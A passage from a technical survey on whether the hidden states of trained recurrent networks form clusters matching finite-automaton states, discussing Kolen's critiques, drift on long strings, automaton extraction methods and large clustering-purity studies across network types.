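Kolen's plots include only strings that the grammar allows. An invalid string can end in the same two letters as a valid one, and their hidden states will then be close together. He acknowledged that it would be hard to separate valid strings from invalid ones with flat boundaries in his random network. The clusters in that network therefore match the nodes only for an input that has followed the grammar so far.

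Trained networks can use symbols older than the last two. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues trained a network with 15 hidden units on Reber strings of at most eight letters. After TSSXXV, the next letter can be P or V, but after TSSSXXV only V fits within the limit. The two inputs share their last five letters. The network gave P an activation of 0.54 after the first and 0.02 after the second, so it had learned to use a small trace of the earlier difference. But remembering eight letters would be enough for this task, so the result doesn't show that the network could track something like parity.

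### What a fair test needs

To attribute a network's clusters to training, a researcher needs to compare them with the same network's clusters before training, using the same test strings, clustering algorithm and number of clusters. The researcher also needs to use a language in which symbols from arbitrarily far back can affect the automaton state.

Neither condition is enough alone. On Reber's grammar, an untrained network may already have pure clusters, so a good score after training could reflect learning or the original bias. On parity, pure clusters rule out sorting by recent symbols, but not every untrained network contracts. A random network with large weights might contain a unit that can store a bit indefinitely, like the sigmoid unit with a weight of 8 described earlier.

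The test strings must also be long enough to produce more hidden states than there are clusters. The one-unit example reaches only 256 hidden states on strings of up to eight symbols. An analyst who allowed 300 clusters could give each state its own cluster and find perfect clustering for parity in an untrained network. Longer strings would produce too many states for this to work.

The original Reber studies included an untrained network, but recent letters are enough to determine most of what their grammar requires. Tiňo and colleagues also included an untrained network, and used a mirrored language that requires memory of earlier letters. They measured prediction rather than cluster purity because no finite automaton recognises that language. Christiansen and Chater compared hidden states before and after training on recursive languages, and found some useful organisation before training.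 Čerňanský, Makula and Beňušková (2007) made a similar comparison for Elman networks.

For a regular language, the parity experiment by Van Rossem and Saxe comes closest to showing learning, because they followed the hidden states throughout training and found that every merger joined the states of equivalent inputs. The networks in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020), trained with noise in their hidden units, also formed clusters on tasks where the last few symbols don't determine the answer. One task was addition in base 4, where a carry can pass through any number of digit pairs that add up to 3. Only one hidden unit in that network fed back into the others, which is enough to remember a carry. Muškardin and colleagues found that ambiguity fell during training, which is stronger evidence of learned states for languages like parity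 than for those where the last few symbols determine the answer.

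## Can hidden states in one cluster have different futures?

Treating a cluster as one state of a machine assumes that all the hidden states in it will lead to the same outputs, whatever symbols follow. A clustering algorithm groups hidden states only by how close together they are now. In *Fool's Gold* (1993), Kolen argued that closeness does not guarantee the same future behaviour, and that the form of an extracted machine may come from how the analyst divided the space.

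### How close hidden states come apart

Kolen starts from automata theory, where two states are the same only if they give the same outputs for all possible future inputs. This is the same test that defines equivalent inputs. In some systems, small differences between states grow at every step even though the values stay within fixed bounds. Mathematicians call this sensitivity to initial conditions, one of the defining features of chaos.

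A simple example is the rule $x \to 2x \bmod 1$, which doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops any whole-number part. Suppose the output is A when $x$ is below 0.5 and B otherwise. (Kolen uses the same rule with three output regions.) The table shows what happens to two starting values 0.01 apart.

| Reading | Starting from 0.30 | Output | Starting from 0.31 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | A | 0.31 | A |
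| 2 | 0.60 | B | 0.62 | B |
| 3 | 0.20 | A | 0.24 | A |
| 4 | 0.40 | A | 0.48 | A |
| 5 | 0.80 | B | 0.96 | B |
| 6 | 0.60 | B | 0.92 | B |
| 7 | 0.20 | A | 0.84 | B |

The outputs agree for six readings and differ at the seventh, when the difference between the two numbers has grown from 0.01 to 0.64. The outputs are the binary digits of the starting number, with A for 0 and B for 1. Sharing the first six digits, as these two numbers do, doesn't restrict the later ones.

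Dividing the space more finely only delays the split. A cell 0.01 wide stretches to 0.64 after six steps, which is too wide to fit on one side of the threshold. A cell a thousand times narrower takes just ten more steps to get that wide. However often the analyst halves the cells, each one still leads to two others, with no input to determine which one follows. Values in the lower half of the range can move to either half, and values in the lowest quarter can move to either of the two lowest quarters.

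The extraction algorithm of Omlin and Giles would hide this problem, because it follows only the first vector to reach each cell. With two cells and a start at 0.30, it records a transition from the lower cell to the upper one and another back, so the extracted machine alternates between A and B, and its fourth output is wrong. With four cells, the machine repeats A, B, A, and its sixth output is its first error. Eight cells happen to be enough for this starting value, because 0.30 soon enters a loop of four values. An irrational starting value never enters a loop, and no finite machine can reproduce its outputs forever.

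Kolen showed that an ordinary recurrent update can behave the same way. His network has three tanh units and outputs A or B depending on whether the first unit is below zero. He started it from 1,000 points inside a ball of radius 0.01 and applied the update repeatedly. After one step the ball had begun to lengthen, and at the seventh step the points first fell on both sides of the output boundary. By 50 steps they had spread over the whole attractor, the set of states the network visits in the long run.

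Kolen chose this network's weights himself, and the network has no input and no task. It proves that tanh networks can spread the states in a tight cluster apart, but not that training produces such networks. A contracting network cannot spread them apart. Kolen's criticism that clusters can exist without any learning therefore applies to contracting networks, while his criticism that clusters may not last applies to chaotic ones.

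### The observers' paradox

Kolen's other argument concerns the analyst's choice of regions. In his example, a dot moves round a circle at constant speed. An observer checks it at regular intervals and writes "r" if it is in the right half and "l" if it is in the left half. The observer counts each run of r's and the run of l's that follows it as one "sentence". If the dot moves 40 degrees between checks, it can produce five r's followed by four l's, over and over. The two halves are equal, so the two runs in a sentence never differ in length by more than one.

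A slower dot produces longer runs. If the observer pools the sentences from dots of every speed, the language contains every string of r's followed by the same number of l's, give or take one. No finite automaton can recognise this language, just as none can recognise the language of 0s followed by equally many 1s. A pushdown automaton can recognise it by adding an item to its stack for each r and removing one for each l, so the language is context-free.

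Now suppose the observer divides the circle into three regions, "r", "c" and "l". Each sentence then has three runs of nearly equal length. A pushdown automaton can compare the r's with the c's, but this empties its stack before it reaches the l's. The language is no longer context-free and belongs to a larger class, the context-sensitive languages, although only the observer's way of recording the dots has changed.

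A dot with one fixed speed produces at most three different sentences when there are two regions, and at most seven when there are three. Any finite set of sentences is a regular language, so the paradox arises only when sentences from dots with different speeds are pooled. *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems* (Kolen and Pollack, 1993) gives a version with only one dot, whose speed changes slowly and chaotically. Its runs reached several hundred symbols, and neighbouring runs were still close in length.

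Kolen and Pollack argue that the dot's angle and speed together do not act as a stack, because a stack can add and remove arbitrary symbols and the dot cannot. They also point out that even the two-region record gives a context-sensitive language if each sentence is taken to end after three runs instead of two. They conclude that a physical system has no complexity class of its own, because the class depends on how someone observes it.

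In automaton extraction, an analyst divides the hidden state space into finitely many cells and draws arrows between them. This produces a finite machine from any network, so the machine's form is not by itself evidence about the network. *Fool's Gold* attributes the apparent match between networks and finite automata to the researcher's bias.

Unlike the dot, a network trained to recognise a language gives answers that an analyst can check a partition against. The task fixes the input symbols and the network's output map fixes the answers, so the set of strings the network accepts doesn't depend on how anyone divides its hidden states. A bad partition can give the wrong machine for that set, and the analyst can find the error by comparing the machine's answers with the network's.

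The dot's regions also lack consistency. After an "r", the next reading may be "r" or "l", depending on exactly where the dot is. If a network's regions are consistent and each has one output, the machine built from them gives the same answers as the network. Two such partitions of the same network might give machines of different sizes, but both machines would accept the same language.

Jacobsson reports another objection, from Peter Tiňo. Kolen's example divides time as well as space, because the observer samples a dot that moves continuously, whereas a recurrent network already runs in discrete steps. This objection does not affect the version with a changing speed, which Kolen and Pollack define step by step. Jacobsson also thinks the underlying problem remains, since different ways of dividing a continuous space can still give different results.

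### Drift on long strings

The hidden states of trained networks do leave their clusters on long strings, though not always in the way Kolen's example suggests. Zeng and colleagues trained a second-order network with four hidden units on the three-0s language, using 100 random strings of at most 15 symbols. Its hidden states formed well-separated clusters on the training strings. On strings of up to 50 symbols, the hidden states stayed in those clusters at first, then drifted towards the middle of the space. The states in the middle all came after the fifteenth symbol, and the network's output for them was no longer clear.

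The same happened in 14 of the 15 successfully trained networks, not counting those for the vending machine, which accepts all long strings because any long series of coins exceeds 30 cents. In these networks, separate clusters merge, so that inequivalent inputs end up with similar hidden states, whereas in Kolen's network one cluster scatters. The sigmoid unit with a weight of 3 loses its stored bit in the same way as merging clusters, because both of its values drift towards 0.5.

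Omlin and Giles also found more errors on longer strings. The table gives the results for the networks they trained on 1,000 strings from the ten-state language and for the automata they extracted from those networks.

| Test strings | Networks | Smallest consistent automata | Other consistent automata |
|---|---|---|---|
| All strings of up to 15 symbols | 0.84% | 0.01% | 0.18% |
| 1,000 random strings of 100 symbols | 4.61% | 0.02% | 2.00% |
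| 1,000 random strings of 1,000 symbols | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.41% |

Omlin and Giles blame the networks' errors on internal states that become less stable as strings get longer. The figures support this only weakly. The "other" automata also make more errors on longer strings, and they cannot drift, but a longer string gives them more chances to take a wrong transition. The networks' error rate also stays the same between 100 and 1,000 symbols, but steadily accumulating drift should have raised it. Some networks may have drifted within the first 100 symbols, and others may have followed a stable but slightly incorrect machine. The plots from Zeng and colleagues are better evidence of drift because they show the hidden states themselves.

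*Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (Chung, Choi and Kim, 2026) explains why some kinds of network drift more than others. It studies affine networks, in which each symbol multiplies the hidden vector by a matrix and adds another vector, with no squashing function. Many newer recurrent models, including Mamba, are affine.

Parity illustrates their main theorem. After reading 11, a network should return to the state it was in, whether "even" or "odd". Suppose each state has one reference vector and an affine network returns to it exactly. Reading 11 must then leave the difference between the two reference vectors unchanged. Because the update is affine, it also leaves any error in that direction unchanged, so the network can't correct the error, and further errors add up. A tanh network can pull hidden states back towards each reference vector.

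Chung and colleagues trained networks on strings of up to 60 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 1,000. The tasks were parity, counting modulo 6, and tracking the order of three objects. A tanh network and a gated network kept at least 90% accuracy at every length on all three tasks. Most affine networks fell below 90% before 1,000 symbols, although several kept at least 90% up to that length on parity.

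They also measured how the clusters deteriorate. They divided the average distance between a hidden state and its class centre by the smallest distance between two class centres, measuring both distances after applying the output weights. When this ratio rises above one half, the classes start to become hard to tell apart. In affine networks tracking the order of three objects, the point at which the ratio passed one half predicted the length at which accuracy failed.

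These results show that drift is not inevitable in a tanh network. The parity network of Van Rossem and Saxe, which was correct on strings of up to 10,000 symbols, shows the same. But these results don't show how common drift is, because Chung and colleagues report only the best result from a search over network sizes, training settings and random starts. Many analysts have to work with a network that someone else trained, which may not be the best of many attempts.

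### When the automaton beats the network

An automaton may give more correct answers than the network it was extracted from if the network drifts and the automaton doesn't. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained second-order networks on the seven Tomita grammars, using strings of 3 to 15 symbols, and extracted automata with k-means. They tested both on 100,000 strings of 200 symbols for each grammar. By the end of training, the automata had perfect scores on all seven grammars. The networks also had perfect scores on the fifth, sixth and seventh, but did worse on the other four, scoring 0.86 on the third, for example.

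The paper labels these scores "classification errors", but 1 is clearly the best score, and the numbers fit the F1 measure. Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections lower F1, but correct rejections don't affect it. On the fifth grammar, half the test strings belong to the language, so a machine that accepts everything would have an accuracy of 0.5 and an F1 score of 0.67, the same score as the automata extracted early in training.

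This matters most for the three-0s language, where the final network scored 0.008 and its automaton scored 1. Only about one in 17 million random strings of 200 symbols avoids three 0s in a row, so the test set can't have contained many strings from the language. If it contained one, the network would score 0.008 by wrongly accepting 255 of the 100,000 strings. So the network may have been wrong on only about 0.3% of the strings.

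Wang and colleagues also found that automata with errors on short strings could outperform their networks on longer ones. They trained networks with nine hidden units on the third and fourth grammars until the networks classified all the short test strings correctly. The automata they extracted were 93% and 98% accurate on the same strings. As the strings grew to 200 symbols, the networks made more errors and the automata made fewer.

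They suggest this may be because longer strings are more likely to fall outside the language, and the faulty automata correctly reject most of those. In the three-0s language, the share of strings that belong falls from 21% at 20 symbols to almost zero at 200. A machine that rejected everything would also classify almost every string of that length correctly, so the result is weak evidence of how good the automata are.

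An automaton that is more accurate than the network is a success for someone who only wants to discover the language and can then discard the network. Kolen accepts that the network's dynamics may not matter in that case. But the extra accuracy makes the automaton a less faithful description of the network. Jacobsson compares a faulty network to a sick patient, whose doctor would learn little from an instrument that describes how the patient would be if completely healthy.

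An experiment in *The Automaton Underneath* (Howe, 2026) suggests that the automaton may still describe something real inside the network. Howe trained affine networks in which each symbol reflects the hidden vector, preserving its length, and then adds another vector. One task was to track the position of one of five objects as two fixed rearrangements shuffled them. Networks trained on 32-step sequences were typically perfect at step 32 but only 20% accurate at step 512, no better than guessing.

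Howe then removed the added vector without retraining, and typical accuracy at step 512 rose to 99%. Across four tasks, this repair worked in 18 of 20 networks that had the fewest reflections needed. The reflections had learned the right automaton, but the added vectors obscured it. That automaton would describe the reflections well, but it would badly misdescribe the unrepaired network's answers on long sequences. The repair was less reliable in parity networks with more reflections than they needed, working in only one or two of every five.

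Wang and colleagues present their experiments partly as an answer to Kolen. For each grammar, they trained ten networks from different random initial hidden states and extracted automata with 13 values of $k$. On average, 75% of the attempts produced a correct automaton, and they concluded that extraction is not sensitive to the initial hidden state. But varying the initial state for training doesn't test Kolen's argument, which is that two nearby hidden states in the same trained network may later separate.

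### Can a robust network behave this way?

Casey's theorem gives a stronger reply to Kolen. If a network computes a regular language robustly, nearby hidden states cannot lead to different answers, because gaps separate the regions for different automaton states, and all hidden states within one region give the same answers when the network reads the same further input.

The hidden states may still move apart within their region, but this sensitivity to small differences is harmful only if it affects the answers. Suppose a network tracks parity with one unit and applies the doubling rule to a second unit that has no effect on the answer. A tight cluster would soon spread out along the second unit, as in Kolen's example, but its states would always give the same parity.

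This reply is correct, but it assumes what the analyst needs to find out. The networks that drifted had learned their training strings but were not robust on long strings. Jacobsson concludes from the theorem that extraction can in principle recover a finite automaton from a network that robustly implements one, but that an analyst with an unfamiliar network can't be sure there is one to recover.

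Blair and Pollack devised a test for this. It checks whether the language a network accepts is regular, without looking for clusters.

1. Lay a grid of points over the space of hidden states, and round the result of every update to the nearest grid point.
2. Collect all the grid points that the network can reach from its initial vector.
3. Divide them into points that the output map accepts and points that it rejects.
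4. If a symbol takes some points in a group to one group and the rest to another, split the group accordingly. Repeat until no group needs splitting.
5. Count the groups, which are the states of a finite automaton.
6. Repeat the whole procedure with a finer grid and compare the counts.

Blair and Pollack prove that if splitting the exact hidden states eventually stops, the resulting automaton gives the same answers as the network on every string. If the network's language is not regular, the splitting never stops. Splitting always stops on a grid, which has finitely many points, so they compare the number of automaton states on a coarse grid and a finer one. A stable number suggests a regular language, and a sharp increase suggests a nonregular one.

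They applied the test to networks with two hidden units, each trained on one of Tomita's original sets of strings. The table gives the number of states they found. Every network in the table had already learned to classify its training strings correctly.

| Grammar | Passes through the training strings | States on a 200 × 200 grid | States on a 500 × 500 grid | States in the minimal automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
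| 1 | 200 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 600 | 341 | 881 | 3 |
| 3 | 400 | 272 | 808 | 5 |
| 4 (three-0s) | 200 | 2,052 | 7,248 | 4 |
| 4 (three-0s) | 400 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 800 | 21 | 7 | 4 |
| 6 | 200 | 7,123 | 39,200 | 3 |
| 6 | 600 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 600 | 264 | 806 | 5 |

Five of the seven networks appeared to accept non-regular languages when they had just learned their training strings. At that point, an analyst could have extracted a small automaton that matched all of a network's training strings, but it would still have differed from the network on other strings. This is the illusion that Kolen warned about, here in networks trained on regular languages. Further training removed it for the fourth and sixth grammars.

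A network can learn a regular language other than the intended one. For the fifth grammar, the splitting procedure produces an automaton with seven states, while the intended language needs only four. Since the procedure produces a minimal automaton, the network's language differs from the intended one.

The early stages of the splitting can also be useful when the language is not regular. At each stage, Blair and Pollack draw an arrow for every move that any point in a group can make, instead of choosing one. Every path the network can take is then also a path through the diagram, so whatever holds for all paths through the diagram also holds for the network. The second diagram is already enough to show that the network trained on the second grammar rejects every string ending in 1. Keeping the conflicting arrows makes a diagram less precise, but it prevents the kind of error that comes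 from following only one vector per cell.

Blair and Pollack describe the test as strong evidence rather than a formal proof. A grid can be too coarse to give the right count, as the 200 × 200 grid was for the fifth grammar. The test also becomes impractical as networks grow. A grid with 500 points in each direction has 250,000 points for two hidden units, but about $4 \times 10^{21}$ for eight. If extraction from a larger network gives a poor automaton, the partition may have been too coarse, or the network's language may not be regular. In 2006, Jacobsson listed how to tell these cases apart as an open problem.

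## How well do clusters match the true states for regular languages?

When researchers know the minimal automaton for a language, they can check directly whether all the hidden states in a cluster correspond to the same automaton state. They have done this for hundreds of languages and well over a thousand networks.

### Clusters in gated networks

Most early evidence for clusters came from Elman and second-order networks. In *Learning with Interpretable Structure from Gated RNN*, Hou and Zhou also looked for clusters in gated networks. They compared Elman networks, GRUs, LSTMs and the minimal gated unit (MGU), which has one gate, compared with two in a GRU and three in an LSTM. They plotted 400 hidden states from each type using t-SNE, which projects high-dimensional points into two dimensions while trying to keep near neighbours together. They counted about 11 groups by eye for the MGU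 and nine each for the GRU and the LSTM.

These plots are weak evidence. The first task was to pick out the string 0110 from the 16 possible strings of four bits, and the test set had 100 strings, which would give exactly 400 hidden states. If the plots come from this task, they contain at most 30 different points, because each hidden state depends only on the bits read so far, and there are only 30 possible sequences of one to four bits. Many of the 400 points would then be duplicates.

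The automata that Hou and Zhou extracted are more informative. They grouped the hidden states with k-means and raised $k$ until the automaton was accurate enough. For the second task, the three-0s language with strings of 5 to 20 symbols, they accepted 70% accuracy. The table gives the number of clusters needed, averaged over five networks of each type.

| Network | Clusters for 100% accuracy on 0110 | Clusters for 70% accuracy on the three-0s language |
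|---|---|---|
| MGU | 6 | 13.6 |
| Elman | 11 | 72.2 |
| GRU | 11.2 | 159.4 |
| LSTM | 14.6 | 31.8 |

The three-0s language needs only four states, and 70% accuracy is a low target because a machine that rejected every random string would be about 57% accurate if the string lengths are evenly spread. Even so, the automata from three of the five GRUs never reached 70% with up to 200 clusters. The average counts each of these failures as 201 clusters, so it understates the number of clusters needed.

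The extraction method may be partly to blame, since it keeps only the most frequent transition for each cluster and symbol. The networks also had three layers of ten units, but the plotted hidden states had only ten dimensions. Hou and Zhou therefore seem to have clustered only one layer and left out the rest of the memory, even though inputs that produce similar states in one layer can produce different states in another.

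### Reading automaton states from hidden states

Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Representing Formal Languages*, used about 500 randomly generated regular languages whose minimal automata had up to 14 states. They ran each string through both the network and the automaton, then trained classifiers, called decoders, to predict the automaton state from the hidden state. Linear decoders did as well as nonlinear ones, but accuracy was generally not very high, and it fell as the automata grew.

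Accuracy rose when the decoder could treat some automaton states as one. An algorithm tried every pair of states, merged the pair that raised accuracy most, and repeated. Having fewer states to choose from always makes prediction easier, so Michalenko and colleagues compared these merges with random ones. The chosen merges raised accuracy more, and relatively few were enough to reach 90%. In a language of simple email addresses, an early merge joined two states that both read a run of letters from a to d, but at different places in the address.

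A network that really gave the same hidden state to inputs from both places would have to make mistakes, because the two places allow different continuations. The training data may explain why the networks could do well without separating them. Each network had only 1,000 training strings, half of them outside the language. Michalenko and colleagues made these rejected strings by swapping or shuffling the characters of accepted ones, so every rejected string had the same characters as some accepted string. The training data would therefore include no address without an @ sign, for example, so training would not penalize a network for accepting one.

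### A test on 1,350 networks

Muškardin and colleagues tested clustering itself on 59 regular languages. Thirty came from random automata with five or ten states, and 24 came from random Moore machines with eight or twelve states. A Moore machine produces one of several outputs in each state, instead of only accepting or rejecting. The other five came from earlier work: three Tomita grammars, the language of simple patterns used by Michalenko and colleagues, and a model of a server for the messaging protocol MQTT.

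The experiment used 24 trained networks for each language, or 1,416 in total. There were four types: Elman networks with tanh, Elman networks with ReLU, LSTMs and GRUs. Each type came in three sizes, with two networks of each size. The sizes depended on the number of transitions in the language's automaton. For example, a ten-state automaton with two symbols has 20 transitions, so its networks had one layer of 20 units, one layer of 30, or two layers of 20.

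The researchers trained each network on 50,000 random strings of 1 to 15 symbols, aiming to continue until it classified 2,000 validation strings perfectly for three passes in a row. They then recorded its hidden states on the validation strings, which gave about 10,000 different vectors per network. They kept the 1,350 networks that were at least 80% accurate on a separate check.

Linear classifiers given the correct labels did very well. Logistic regression separated the hidden states by automaton state without error in 1,235 networks (91%), and linear discriminant analysis did so in 1,003 (74%). According to the paper's appendix, the mean weighted ambiguity was 0.004 for logistic regression and 0.009 for linear discriminant analysis. In the main text, both means are ten times smaller, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.

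The next table gives the appendix's figures for the clustering algorithms. Here $n$ is the number of states in the minimal automaton, and a perfect clustering has an ambiguity of 0.

| Method | Average number of clusters | Mean weighted ambiguity | Highest weighted ambiguity | Perfect clusterings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means, $k = n$ | 8.5 | 0.395 | 0.929 | 49 (4%) |
| K-means, $k = 2n$ | 16 | 0.200 | 0.920 | 209 (15%) |
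| K-means, $k = 4n$ | 33 | 0.068 | 0.904 | 432 (32%) |
| K-means, $k = 8n$ | 67 | 0.018 | 0.674 | 783 (58%) |
| DBSCAN, radius 0.5 | 200 | 0.179 | 0.721 | 368 (27%) |
| DBSCAN, radius 1.5 | 99 | 0.050 | 0.939 | 639 (47%) |
| OPTICS | 156 | 0.134 | 0.544 | 16 (1%) |
| Mean shift, estimated bandwidth | 1.35 | 0.878 | 0.998 | 84 (6%) |
| Mean shift, 1/4 of that bandwidth | 136 | 0.011 | 0.943 | 1,296 (96%) |
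| Mean shift, 1/8 of that bandwidth | 391 | 0.005 | 0.912 | 1,331 (99%) |

The strong form of the hypothesis, with one cluster per automaton state, does badly. With as many clusters as states, k-means found a perfect clustering in only 49 networks, compared with 783 when it had eight times as many clusters as states. A single stray vector among 10,000 is enough to make a clustering imperfect. The mean ambiguity was 0.018, so most of the failures were small, but the worst clustering had an ambiguity of 0.674.

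Mean shift has the best scores, but it often hardly grouped the vectors. To save time, Muškardin and colleagues ran it on a quarter of the hidden states, or about 2,500 per network. It found 391 clusters on average, or about six vectors per cluster. In the most extreme case it found 1,448 clusters, with fewer than two vectors each. The researchers say this weakens their finding.

The next wider bandwidth gives a better compromise. Its clustering was perfect in 96% of networks, with an average of 136 clusters, or about 18 vectors per cluster. That is still twice as many clusters as k-means used at $k = 8n$. The sample was also smaller, which makes a perfect clustering easier to achieve because there are fewer vectors to misplace.

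### Why so many clusters?

Muškardin and colleagues conclude that the networks learned non-minimal representations, which follow the language correctly but use several states where one would be enough. For example, the five-state automaton for the three-0s language has two versions of state A.

Such duplicates are likely, because a hand-built Elman network has a cluster for every transition, and the parity experiments described earlier showed that training can leave many redundant states. In the 2023 version of their study, Muškardin and colleagues also added random noise to the weights of hand-built networks and retrained them. Among the 95 networks that reached 100% accuracy, k-means found a perfect clustering in only three at $k = n$, but in 90 at $k = 8n$. These networks started with several clusters per state, and the clusters largely survived retraining or re-formed.

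For networks trained from scratch, the need for a large $k$ is less conclusive, because k-means can require extra clusters even when the hidden states for each automaton state form a single group. scikit-learn's user guide describes k-means as suited to clusters of even size. An automaton may spend most of its time in one or two states, such as a dead state, so the groups can be very uneven in size.

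Suppose state A has 900 hidden states spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, while states B and C have 50 each, at 2 and 2.3. With $k = 3$, the correct clustering has a total squared distance of 75 from points to their cluster centres. Splitting A in half and merging B and C lowers the total to 21. K-means minimises this total, so its best solution is the wrong clustering. As $k$ increases, the best solution continues to divide A and does not separate B from C until $k = 6$, twice the number of states.

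The extracted automata are not conclusive evidence of duplicate clusters either. Muškardin and colleagues found that all the automata they extracted from perfect clusterings were non-minimal, but a method that makes every cluster a state and starts with four times as many clusters as necessary will almost always produce surplus states. DBSCAN provides better evidence because the analyst doesn't set the number of clusters. Even at the larger radius, it found about 99 dense groups per network, for automata with at most 12 states.

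K-means divides hidden states into cells even when they don't form separate groups. The 783 perfect clusterings therefore show that a modest number of cells can separate the automaton states in most of these networks, but not that there are gaps between the cells.

### The points that DBSCAN leaves out

DBSCAN and OPTICS leave isolated points unassigned, and the paper does not explain how it scores them. The results suggest that it counts them all as one cluster. The scikit-learn versions of both algorithms label every unassigned point −1, so this would happen unless the analyst removed those points first.

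DBSCAN's weighted ambiguity rose from 0.066 at a radius of 1 to 0.179 at 0.5 and 0.290 at 0.25, although a smaller radius normally makes clusters purer by breaking them up and leaving more points unassigned. The plain average never exceeded 0.005 at these three radii. One large, mixed cluster among about 200 pure ones would produce this pattern. OPTICS shows the same contrast, with a plain average of 0.006 and a weighted average of 0.134.

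If this explanation is right, the table understates how well the clusters that DBSCAN and OPTICS found match the true states. A clustering could count as perfect only if all its unassigned points belonged to one automaton state. But ignoring those points would overstate the match, because an analyst who extracts an automaton needs an automaton state for every hidden state the network visits.

DBSCAN's radius is also hard to choose because the distances between hidden states vary in scale from network to network. Tanh keeps every unit between −1 and 1, while ReLU sets no upper limit. Distances also tend to grow with the number of units. A radius of 0.5 can be large in one network and tiny in another. In the retrained hand-built networks, DBSCAN worked better with smaller radii.

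### Accuracy, training and type of network

Among networks trained on regular languages, the more accurate ones tended to have purer clusters, with a correlation of −0.80 between accuracy and weighted ambiguity. Part of this correlation may come from the scoring method, which can make well-organised hidden states look mixed if the network has learned a slightly different language.

Muškardin and colleagues also tracked the two measures during training. Ambiguity fell as accuracy rose, with rank correlations of −0.87 for an Elman network, −0.96 for an LSTM and −0.90 for a GRU. A rank correlation measures how consistently one quantity falls as the other rises, whether or not the relation is a straight line.

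This pattern may explain why Michalenko and colleagues had to merge automaton states before they could decode them accurately, while logistic regression in the later study could usually decode them without merging. The later networks were trained on 50 times as many strings, and the researchers aimed for perfect validation scores. Networks that learned the language less well should have more mixed hidden states.

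GRUs had the lowest ambiguity of the four types, and Elman networks with ReLU had the highest, even for logistic regression. Muškardin and colleagues suggest that tanh units tend to settle near their limits of −1 and 1, which would draw hidden states into clusters, whereas ReLU units have no upper limit. Both linear classifiers separated the automaton states perfectly in 278 of the 346 GRUs (80%, though given as 88% in the paper's text). In those networks, the ambiguity of k-means with $k = 8n$ never exceeded 0.034.

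This ranking conflicts with earlier results from Hou and Zhou, whose GRUs needed the most clusters on the three-0s language. Hou and Zhou measured the accuracy of extracted automata instead of purity, used only five GRUs per task, and apparently clustered just part of each network's memory. The 2024 ranking is more reliable because it covers many more languages and networks.

Ginn and colleagues nevertheless chose Elman networks for extracting transducers. They argue that in LSTMs and GRUs the next hidden state depends on more than the current one, because memory cells retain information about earlier states. This objection does not apply to GRUs, or to LSTMs if the analyst treats the memory cell as part of the hidden state. Ginn and colleagues also tried DBSCAN and OPTICS on their real-word data and found no clear advantage over k-means.

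### How far the results reach

Muškardin and colleagues used a significance test to check whether weighted ambiguity was below 0.05 in at least 95% of networks. Only mean shift with the narrowest bandwidth, the method that produced the most clusters, passed. Every other clustering method and both linear classifiers failed. Even the one positive result may be less certain than it looks, because the 1,350 networks come from only 59 languages, with up to 24 networks per language, and so are not independent.

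Muškardin and colleagues recorded hidden states on strings of at most 15 symbols, the same length as in training, whereas the drift that Zeng and colleagues saw began after the fifteenth symbol. Muškardin and colleagues report that ambiguity stayed constant on sequences of 100 to 200 symbols if the network remained accurate at that length, but this doesn't cover networks that drift. They also recorded the hidden states on the strings they had used to decide when to stop training, so most networks were probably perfect or nearly perfect on the strings that produced the clusters.

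Muškardin and colleagues also used small networks, because clustering the hidden states of very large ones would have required an extra step to reduce the number of dimensions. They set the size of each network and the value of $k$ using the known automaton, which an analyst with an unfamiliar network can't do.

The study also makes little comparison with untrained networks. In many randomly generated automata, some short run of symbols leads to the same state from any starting point, so after such a run the most recent symbols are enough to determine the state. Kolen's argument implies that a network with small random weights may already sort many inputs correctly. The three training curves show that purity improved for those networks, but the study does not give scores before training for the full set of languages. It is therefore unclear how much of the 58% at $k = 8n$ comes from learning.

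The fifth Tomita grammar is a better test in this respect because, as with parity, recent symbols alone don't determine the state. Muškardin and colleagues extracted an automaton from a network trained on this grammar, using a perfect k-means clustering with $k = 4n$. In the 2023 version, they report that minimising the automata from perfect clusterings gave the correct automata.

### State-space models and transformers

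Mamba and many other affine models are state-space models, which can process long sequences efficiently. Most tests of these models on finite automata measure their outputs. *On the Expressiveness and Length Generalization of Selective State-Space Models* (2024) introduced SD-SSM, a state-space model that learned complex automata with a single layer. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) introduced a more efficient design, PD-SSM, and compared both with Mamba. The models were trained on sequences of up to 40 symbols and tested on predicting the automaton's final state for sequences of up to 500.

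The comparison used three automata with 60 states each. Single-layer Mamba scored between 10.6 and 24.1 out of 100, while SD-SSM and PD-SSM both scored 100 on all three. Because the required output is the automaton state itself, a perfect score means that the output map can separate the hidden states by automaton state, but as with linear separability, this doesn't require the hidden states to form clusters.

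In *Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning*, Fishell, Kouteili and Santolucito (2026) trained simple linear state-space models to imitate controllers from the SYNTCOMP competition. These controllers are finite machines that respond to requests. The models reproduced the outputs perfectly on a third of the tasks. For one task where the model succeeded, the researchers recorded its hidden states after 1,000 random input sequences and reduced them to two dimensions, keeping the directions in which the states varied most.

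The automaton's states overlapped in this picture. The adjusted Rand index between the clusters and the automaton's states was 0.414, where 0 is a chance match and 1 is an exact match. Normalised mutual information was 0.600 on a scale from 0 to 1. Fishell and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to imitate the automaton without forming a matching set of discrete states.

This result is evidence against one compact cluster per state, but weaker evidence against pure clusters in general. Groups that overlap in a two-dimensional projection may be well separated in the full space. Both scores also fall when one automaton state has several clusters, even if every cluster is pure. A linear classifier trained on the full hidden states would show whether the states mix in the full space.

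*Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) ran that kind of test on the vectors that transformers compute at each position. It trained transformers to predict the next symbol in three regular languages. The transformers reached 100% accuracy on two, and in both cases the vectors were linearly separable by automaton state. On the third, the best accuracy was 98.3%, and the vectors for different states were so intermixed that even a nonlinear classifier could not separate them completely.

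## Does the hypothesis hold when the task needs a counter, a stack or degrees of belief?

Every regular language has a minimal automaton with finitely many states, so a finite set of pure clusters is possible in principle. Other tasks need a memory with no limit on its number of states, and a finite set of clusters cannot represent them all.

### Why a finite set of clusters cannot hold a count

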